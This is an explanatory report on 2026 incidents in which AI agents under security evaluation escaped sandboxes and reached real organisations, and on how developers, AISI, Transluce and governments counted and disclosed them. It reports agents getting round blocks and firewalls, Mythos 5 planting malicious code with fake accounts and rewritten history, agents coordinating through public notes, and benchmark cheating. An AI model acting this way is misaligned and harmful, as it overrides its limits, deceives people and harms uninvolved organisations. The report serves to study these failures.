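Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others, largely because of the attempts to stop, though it has also studied this one less. The model never claimed to be in a simulation, and almost never considered that the machine might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise.

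The wider search that followed found nothing else "of similar or worse severity". On 9 October Anthropic disclosed less severe events, involving four types of unintended action by its models. In one case, Claude sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July. Anthropic found this out on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic also reported 20 incomplete visa applications.

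Police forces want tips from the public and visa forms are there for people to fill in, so neither example is a break-in. In terms of permission, both are closer to the German wiki case than to the use of a stolen password. Someone still has to deal with the result, and a search for hacking incidents might miss these cases.

### Meta and Google

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their Irregular cases themselves. Meta and Google confirmed theirs after journalists had reported them, and they have published much less.

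Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, published in The Information in early August, was the first report about Meta. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the internet during a security evaluation, breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta told Gizmodo that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given one of its models internet access. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, Meta also said that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service and that Irregular had alerted Meta to the breach.

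Meta has not confirmed that the model changed anything inside the company. It told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would issue a "full retrospective", but none seems to have appeared. Outsiders would have to guess what the model was trying to do, how it reacted to signs that the target was real, and whether the affected organisation has had any help.

Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, during a capture-the-flag task against a fictional company with a real company's name. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Irregular ran this test as well. In one run the model guessed passwords until it got in. In two others it found login details in a public code repository and used them on protected systems. *Gemini hacked multiple companies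 in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that the model did not retrieve any information.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had made sure the three companies knew about the intrusions and had worked with the testing firm on changes to its procedures. Google maintains that no damage occurred and that Gemini's behaviour was not misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google's main argument is that Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies.

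Anthropic made much the same judgement in July and later revised it. Google may be right about its own models, which seem to have done less than Claude. But Anthropic's research model also stopped when it recognised a real company, and the replays suggested that it would usually have carried on. It is too early to accept that Gemini's stop reflected good judgement without similar replays, and the news reports of Google's statement mention none.

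A spokesperson for Irregular told Sabin that the firm had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July, so Google probably knew about the intrusions for well over a month before the public did.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv and formerly called Pattern Labs, published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. It deals mainly with the exercise that had the unfortunate company name.

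The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get sensitive data, with many steps from surveying the company's systems to avoiding detection. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name does not belong to a real company or website, but it missed this one, which it attributes to "human oversight" and to the real domain being little known. The instructions gave the mock target's internal addresses, and the models stayed there in nearly every run. In a few runs, models targeted the real domain. One of them also visited another site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

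Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The problem was hard to spot because the models typically strayed late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and because the log of a model doing its job in a hacking test looks like the log of an attack. Irregular also works fast, usually completing a set of thousands of simulations in two or three days.

These difficulties are real, but other parts of Irregular's account are less convincing. Irregular writes that the public disclosures all refer to one underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario", and that they are "not materially separate incidents". However, Anthropic reported that its three July incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. The malicious package and the scan of 9,000 targets were unrelated to the company name. The common issue could be an open internet connection, but the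 incidents can't all have come from a single scenario.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made the related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents can share a root cause and still be separate incidents. He also found three explanations in Irregular's post for the name match: its staff made a mistake, the domain was too obscure to find, and a domain can appear after the test has been designed. Irregular's plan to recheck names continually would directly address only the last of these. The post gave no incident total or dates, and Woodward concluded that an outside reader could not falsify anything in it.

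Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Google had not commented by then, and Irregular later confirmed that the Gemini case involved the same security issues. Either Irregular did not consider Google relevant in August, or its statement was wrong. Readers of the post had no way to know that a fourth developer also had a case.

It is also unclear how far the open connection was an error. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic mentions both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding, and has said it is approaching the fixes as if it were responsible. A source familiar with the matter told Sabin that these evaluations typically had internet access, and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled internet access.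 If the source is right, there may have been no faulty setting in some cases, because Irregular expected the model to have internet access even though the prompt told the model it had none.

### Other developers

ComplexDiscovery's August comparison, *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, includes only one model from a Chinese developer, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The report about it came from Frontier Security, a US testing firm, rather than from Moonshot. Kimi K3 was supposed to solve a security benchmark that AISI had written. The sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed connections to GitHub for software maintenance. The model used that access to download the benchmark's files and read the answers.

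This was cheating but hardly an intrusion, since the files were public and Frontier's own settings let the model reach them. It fits better in a list of tests that went wrong than in one of agents breaking into outside systems. Frontier sells evaluations, so it has some commercial interest in such findings.

ComplexDiscovery's article lists no cases from xAI, Microsoft or Amazon. This is weak evidence that they have had none, because the article also lists none from Google, even though Gemini's intrusions had happened three months earlier.

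### The causes that recur

The accounts from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all involve Irregular's test environments. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular evaluation because it had the same name as a fictional target. The models had also found and used credentials for the site.

| Developer | How the case became public | What its models reached | Did a fictional name match a real one? |
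| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Own announcements, 30 July and 9 September | Outside systems in four incidents | Yes, in one incident |
| OpenAI (Irregular test only) | Own announcement, 4 August | One website | Yes |
| Meta | Confirmed after a press report, early August | One company | Meta has not said; Irregular told Reuters it was the issue Anthropic had disclosed |
| Google | Confirmed after a press report, 18 September | Three companies | Yes |

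Some of these rows may describe the same victim. Irregular refers to one real domain that "different models" from several customers attacked. Anthropic found that the user list of the company Opus 4.7 accessed already included entries such as "ctf@example.com". It suspects that other AI agents had created them. If so, models from several developers broke into a small company with poor security over a period of months. No developer has named the company, so outsiders can't confirm this or rule it out.

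The name match explains why the models attacked that particular company, but not the attack on Hugging Face, in which Irregular had no part, or most of Anthropic's incidents. ComplexDiscovery warns against treating the disclosures as one failure repeated several times, and the technical routes did differ. But the article also classifies Anthropic's incidents as configuration failures, based on the July account, which Anthropic has since revised.

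The agents also often strayed after getting stuck. Opus 4.7 could not find the hidden text on its assigned target, the research model's target had shut down, and Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target. The agents on OpenAI's message board were mostly stuck too, on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Mythos 5 fits this pattern less well because it chose its plan early, but it too kept looking for ways around every obstacle.

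Anthropic's replays suggest that it would help to let a model end a broken task without penalty. When the researchers told the research model it could do this, it stopped in every replay within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. When they told it only after it had started debating whether the internet was real, it stopped in just 40% of replays, even with ten steps to do so.

Anthropic's rules for outside testers, published on 31 August, address several of these causes. Testers must confirm beforehand that a task is solvable and that the sandbox is sealed, and monitor the agent as it works. They must also tell the agent which systems it may access, and phrase limits as instructions. For example, they should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the model finds that the connection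 is open.

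## What did evaluators, governments and affected organisations report themselves?

Developers found most of the cases described so far by searching their own transcripts. Other parties have different evidence. Evaluators have transcripts of their own tests, website owners have traffic logs, and outside researchers have whatever the agents left in public. Hugging Face detected an intrusion and worked out that an AI agent was behind it, but few other affected organisations have done this.

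### The UK institute's incident

In late July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare two of its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. On the morning of 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

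AISI published its report on 4 August. It had found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against treating 17 and 2 as rates, because AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. Comparing the share of runs affected (about 21% against 3%) is fairer, but the test conditions may still have differed. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

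That agent worked for 34 hours. After failing to solve the exercise by the intended methods, it noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub. It wrongly concluded that a stranger's project was part of the target. It planned to hide malicious code in the project's software and wait for an automatic update to carry the code back into the exercise. It included a working bug fix to make the change look attractive.

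A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence, and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer still refused the change. The Hacker News writes that accepting it would have compromised anyone developing the software and anyone who later downloaded it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

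One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts and files that the first agent had left behind. OpenAI's agents had done something similar on a far larger scale a few weeks earlier, so leaving notes for other agents isn't limited to OpenAI's test environment.

AISI attributed the behaviour partly to its own mistakes. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole cause. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable, and that it had no system designed to monitor evaluations in real time.

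The alert went off because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that took a less conspicuous route might have carried on for longer. AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

On the same day, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered findings from a second testing organisation, Irregular, whose tests had produced the case that OpenAI announced on 4 August.

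### Two investigations of the same attack

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. They had shared transcripts and discussed their findings during the work, so their agreement on a point is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent groups. AISI is giving METR access for an independent review.

An agent on a long task can't keep all its earlier work in view, so it periodically condenses the work into a summary and continues from that. In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change, and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet,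 or asked it about the target.

With about four such additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models the researchers tested this way, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models, all of them versions of Claude.

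AISI calls the underlying problem "motivated reasoning", much the same as what Anthropic had called biased reasoning in September. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every such argument they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model.

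Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also relies on replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. When the researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

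Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that the model treats its own progress notes as evidence that it has already checked the plan. Anthropic also called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen this kind of dishonesty in any internal evaluation.

Timing probably explains why Anthropic's warning prevented most attacks while AISI's 16 additions of evidence prevented none. Anthropic gave the warning before the attack, while AISI added its evidence when the model was about to submit the code. The only late change that worked in AISI's experiment was an instruction. This fits Anthropic's September replays, in which a reminder about scope also worked better than hints that the target was real.

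The two organisations disagree about the newer models. AISI built another test of 100 simulated scenarios, in which an agent stuck on a security exercise can attack an outsider's software. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
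| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being evaluated. AISI isn't confident that training was responsible, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well elsewhere, and neither set of replays can rule this out. AISI's caution seems right to me on this evidence.

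GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a network it believed to be real. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but when it held back, it mostly wrote that the attack looked impractical. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also cited practical obstacles more than harm.

Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This may be true, since fake accounts and messages to strangers are fairly blatant, but the monitor Anthropic tested on the earlier Mythos 5 incident missed almost everything.

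### What Transluce found in public records

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, had no transcripts and worked from the public records of urlquery.net, a free service that opens a web address for the user and checks it for threats. Agents with restricted internet access had discovered that they could use the service to fetch pages.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 23 September 2026) identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. In three cases, the agents failed to get data by ordinary means and then probed the site for weaknesses. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a site for US public statistics, in May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in June. None of the exploits seems to have worked. At the Australian institute, a firewall blocked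 the agents, and they fetched the file, which was already public, from a server the institute used for testing.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had mostly reported incidents from security evaluations, where a model has been told to attack something. The agents in Transluce's cases were only looking up statistics, which suggests that the behaviour is not confined to hacking exercises.

Transluce tied the Australian and Data USA probes to OpenAI because their targets, tactics and timing matched those of the German wiki agents, which OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own. It did not make that link for New Mexico. The earliest clear case dates from 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one workaround after another. There are weaker signs from November 2025, and similar activity as late as 16 September 2026. Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may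 have learned these tricks over one or more training runs, but acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove it. OpenAI's training records might show whether this happened.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in the same way. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude and unsuccessful attempt to get past its filters. The requests matched a question in a public Google benchmark about which of four states had the most school counsellors per pupil reported as a victim of racial harassment. Over 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning "oai".

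Agents looking for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911 also sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attack code. Transluce did not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI. It found no case in either set of records where agents had reached non-public information on US or Canadian government sites. According to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*, the Department of Education reported no impact on its services, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security saw no sign of a compromise.

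Public records can show that requests happened and when, but they don't reveal the agents' reasoning or most of their actions elsewhere. On 14 June agents used a throwaway email address to try to register a urlquery.net account. Registered users can make their scans private, so a successful attack could have left nothing for Transluce to find.

### Australia

On the day Transluce published its first report, the Australian government announced a more serious intrusion that was not among the three Transluce described. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files.

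The agent had been researching public spending on medicines. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server, though public accounts don't describe the files' contents. OpenAI told Information Age, in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

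The government was angrier about the delay. The intrusion happened on 18 June, and OpenAI found it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, after another 30 days, by emailing a public mailbox on 10 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, on 15 September. Officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

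OpenAI's review had found the breach by the start of those 30 days, so they are the hardest part of the delay to excuse. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that on 29 September the company apologised and accepted that it should have notified the government sooner.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate, and a taskforce to review how the government handles cyber incidents involving AI. An inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and why Australia's security agencies did not notice the access. The government has closed the portal, which ran on an old system, and moved its data elsewhere.

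Albanese also named three other bodies whose sites the agents might have used, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles said that those interactions appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Transluce had just published evidence that agents probed the institute's site for weaknesses and got around its controls on automated visitors. The file was public, so both descriptions can be true of the same visit, but people who read only the government's account would not know that the agents had tried to break in.

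### Who noticed first

India's cyber response agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory on 15 October about cases that several AI providers had voluntarily disclosed to it. The advisory did not name the providers, and none of the affected organisations had noticed the access to their systems. In October and November, the evaluator Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI, whose site Trajectory's agents had probed, each published a report on that incident. Hugging Face and OpenAI have also each given an account of their incident, but for most other incidents only one account is public.

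| Case | Who noticed first | What the affected organisation knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Detected the breach itself |
| Open-source project in AISI's test | Apparently a bystander on GitHub, then AISI | The maintainer rejected the code |
| Anthropic's three July cases | Anthropic, from transcripts | The two companies it had reached by 30 July had not noticed |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, 54 days later | Had not noticed; learned after 84 days |
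| US Department of Education | Transluce, from public records | Transluce told it after 100 days |
| Cases in the Indian advisory | The AI providers | None had noticed |

Affected organisations and bystanders mostly caught agents that did something conspicuous, such as taking over servers or arguing with a maintainer in public, and missed most of those that entered quietly, sometimes with a working password. Developers and evaluators can find these quieter cases, but many turned up only because someone went back through old transcripts after July. Which cases are known therefore depends heavily on who has searched, and a developer may have nothing to report only because it has not looked.

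More cases have almost certainly gone undetected, though this evidence gives no way to estimate how many. Some may involve developers that have disclosed nothing. On 14 October a volunteer post listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* reported that Grok 4.5 and several MiniMax and GLM models had tried to get around bot checks and registration at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. The post did not establish that any succeeded. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark, so the developer may not have the transcripts.

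## How many incidents have there been, and can the companies' figures be compared?

Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. The published totals differ mostly because they count different things. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of incidents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, and more than 80 after adding other documented cases. Manifold Security, another security company, lists 59 incidents in a ledger that starts in July 2025. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by late September, and California claims the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

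### Agents, actions, runs, incidents and organisations

The 30 accounts in TechRadar's article cover unauthorised actions of any kind during training or evaluation. The writer estimates that about half reached an outside party, so about 15 are the kind this report covers. Manifold's ledger covers harmful actions that an agent's operator did not intend, including sandbox escapes, which need not affect anyone outside the company.

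OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is the number of organisations it notified. OpenAI sends notices even in doubtful cases, so some of those organisations may have suffered no intrusion. One group of agents could also account for many of the notices.

Accurate figures for even a single attack can differ widely, depending on what is counted. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built largely from news reports, lists the attack on Hugging Face as one incident with 12 reports. METR counted about 700 agents that took part. California's complaint puts the number of actions at roughly 17,600.

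The figure of 17,600 actions comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, and its meaning has changed as others have repeated it. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes an August letter from 15 state attorneys general that attributed more than 17,000 actions to one agent. California's complaint gives the number alongside 700 agents and an attack of two and a half days, although Hugging Face's reconstruction covered 9 to 13 July. These figures don't establish an average of about 25 actions per agent, because Hugging Face counted actions in the logs it could recover, while METR counted agents in OpenAI's transcripts, and nobody has shown that the two sets of records cover the same activity.

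Companies also group runs into incidents differently. Anthropic treats four runs that attacked the same company as one incident. Google's Gemini models entered three companies in three runs of one exercise, which makes three incidents if we group by victim and one if we group by exercise. Irregular, which built the exercise, groups by cause and would count most of the four developers' cases as a single issue. The AI Incident Database has one entry for AISI's test, in which AISI counted ten runs and 19 actions by models from two developers.

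Adding up the developers' figures could also count a victim more than once if models from several developers broke into the same unnamed company.

### California's lawsuit

The highest official figure for any one company comes from a lawsuit. The California Attorney General's Office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. The state argues that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

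California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

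Because the penalty is per violation, the maximum depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe at most $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, and at most $44 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions. The court may well use neither unit, because much of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public.

California's complaint against OpenAI asserts that the company "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), gives the figure as "at least 80", which is only slightly different. A more important difference is that The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the office as calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which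 counts cyber incidents rather than losses of control. An agent that got onto the internet against its instructions and read a public web page might count as a loss of control, but few people would call that a cyber incident.

Infobae, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had published only 27 of the 80. If the two numbers use the same unit, which is doubtful, about two thirds of the cases were unknown to the public. TechRadar's writer found roughly 30 accounts from four companies together. If 27 of those were OpenAI's, only about three would be left for the other companies, yet Anthropic alone had disclosed four break-ins and several lesser events by October. California and the TechRadar writer were therefore probably counting different things. The writer's own total of more than 80 covers several companies, so it shouldn't be taken as support for California's figure.

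California has the total number of incidents but apparently not the details. It subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and OpenAI replied with a 14-page letter about matters it had already disclosed, according to Infobae. The complaint says that the state has received blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state can't tell which of the 80 incidents were serious without a date, a description and an affected organisation for each.

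OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a fuller statement, in which Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent report and the company's stronger safeguards. He neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80. He is right that other labs have had the problem, since all four developers have had cases, but that doesn't address the charge that OpenAI withheld most of its own.

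No court has tested the allegations, and the complaint contains at least one doubtful detail. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in OpenAI's published account, the company made the connection itself and then told Hugging Face.

### Why the published rates can't rank developers

Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 4.3 per 100,000. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The second rate is about 1,900 times the first, but this doesn't show that any company's models are that much worse. Nine of the ten runs AISI flagged involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, so Anthropic's models account for most of the cases in both counts.

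The tests gave models very different opportunities to cause an incident. AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access and set each agent one of two long exercises. Anthropic's 141,006 runs included any in which Claude could have reached the internet, and most of its security evaluations use environments with no internet connection. An agent that solves a short task in a sealed sandbox adds to the denominator even though it had no chance to cause an incident.

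The organisations' prompts also had different faults. Anthropic's wrongly told the models that they were offline, and some of AISI's pushed agents to go out of scope.

Differences in safeguards may explain little of the gap between AISI's and Anthropic's rates. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, a legal comparison, notes that AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Anthropic also ran its tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models. This is a reason not to apply either rate to commercial products, as Eurasia Review warns about AISI's figures.

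The two organisations counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions, such as creating fake accounts and proposing malicious code. The maintainer refused that code, so AISI's most alarming run might not have met Anthropic's criterion. AISI also had only 122 runs to examine, whereas Anthropic had to rely on AI agents to search its transcripts, and they missed the break-in from January.

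AISI's 122 runs were not independent, because later agents found the first agent's messages and reused its accounts. By leaving those messages in public, the first agent may have raised the total of ten. In a random sample, ten in 122 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4.5% to 14%, but that range can't be relied on when the runs influenced one another.

The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate. Anthropic's later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and brought the number of runs with known break-ins to seven, including the one from January. The resulting rate is about 1.5 runs per 100 million transcripts, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate, even though Anthropic had found more incidents. Most of the added transcripts had nothing to do with hacking exercises.

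OpenAI's figures have the same problem. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 58% of the roughly 1,200 on the message board. OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents on the evaluation, so the attackers were between 0.7% and 3.5% of the total. The 58% figure is useful for studying what agents do once they can talk to each other, and the lower range for estimating how often an agent in such a test joins an attack. Neither can be compared with Anthropic's rate, because Anthropic's models worked alone.

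Irregular's estimate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations looks close to Anthropic's 4.3 per 100,000. This may be partly because Anthropic's July incidents all came from Irregular's environments. Irregular has not published the numbers behind its estimate, and Google and Meta have given no denominator.

A fair comparison of models would need the same task, the same network access and the same definition of a failure. AISI's later simulations come closer to this than any of the incident counts, but they measure how models behave in a simulation, not how often real incidents happen.

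### How long did it take?

Dates are easier to compare than totals because every company measures time in the same units. The table gives the dates for six cases, from the event to its publication. Where a company has given only a month, the last column shows the possible range.

| Case | Event | Detected | Affected organisation told | Made public | Days from event to publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
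| Hugging Face | From 11 July | By Hugging Face, by 13 July; by OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July | 5 (Hugging Face); 10 (OpenAI) |
| AISI's test | From 25 July | 28 July | GitHub, before publication | 4 August | 10 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 83 |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the government | 97 |
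| Earliest of Anthropic's July cases | April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | 91–120 |
| Gemini and three companies (Google) | May | Irregular told developers in late July | No date published | 18 September | 110–140 |

In the two cases detected fastest, security monitoring caught the agents while they were active or soon afterwards. The Hugging Face case is also the only one in the table where the affected organisation went public before the developer knew it was responsible.

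Anthropic took 72 days to notice the police tip, nine more to tell the police and another two to publish, a total of 83 days. Its earliest July case went unnoticed for at least 85 days, and the company published six days after finding it. Faster publication would have saved little time in either case. By contrast, about seven weeks passed between Irregular's notice to the developers and Google's public confirmation.

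The dates in the table show that OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened and 30 days after discovering it. TechRadar's article reports this correctly, but some accounts count all 84 days from the discovery, which makes OpenAI's delay after the discovery look nearly three times as long as it was.

Evidence can also be lost during these delays, because organisations typically keep security logs for about 90 days, according to TechRadar. Services Australia was told after 84 days. The organisation in Anthropic's April case was told after at least 88 days, so its logs may already have been gone, in which case the only remaining record would be held by the company whose agent broke in.

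The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says OpenAI and Anthropic each held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. This is clearly right about Anthropic and partly right about OpenAI, which was investigating a break-in to its own computers. The firm's further claim that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves is too broad, because Hugging Face did.

### Manifold's ledger

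Manifold has made the broadest attempt to measure what companies leave out. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold's ledger, which had 59 publicly reported incidents as of 30 October. For each incident, Manifold noted which details the public record included and how complete they were.

The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the 59 incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% (about seven) with the exact model and version. Manifold also found that 92% of "core details" about the agents' setup, such as their instructions and reasoning settings, were not fully public.

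The low figure for models seems plausible. OpenAI first described one of the models that attacked Hugging Face only as a "pre-release model", and Anthropic calls one of its own an "internal research test model". Outsiders can't tell from such labels whether two incidents involved the same system, or whether customers now use it. A missing root cause is harder to interpret. Anthropic has published long analyses of its incidents but says it has not found a single root cause, so a strict scorer could give it a lower score for admitting this.

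Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was so long it "might as well be two years". But the 70-day median combines the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it then took to disclose it. A developer that discovers an incident on day 69 and publishes the next day has the same figure as one that knew from the start and waited until day 70. The table above suggests that noticing often took longer than disclosing.

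The median is also probably too low because it leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed. The ledger also ends in September 2026, so it could include a late-summer incident only if the incident became public quickly. Four of the six cases in the table took longer than 70 days to be disclosed, though these are a few prominent cases and not a representative sample.

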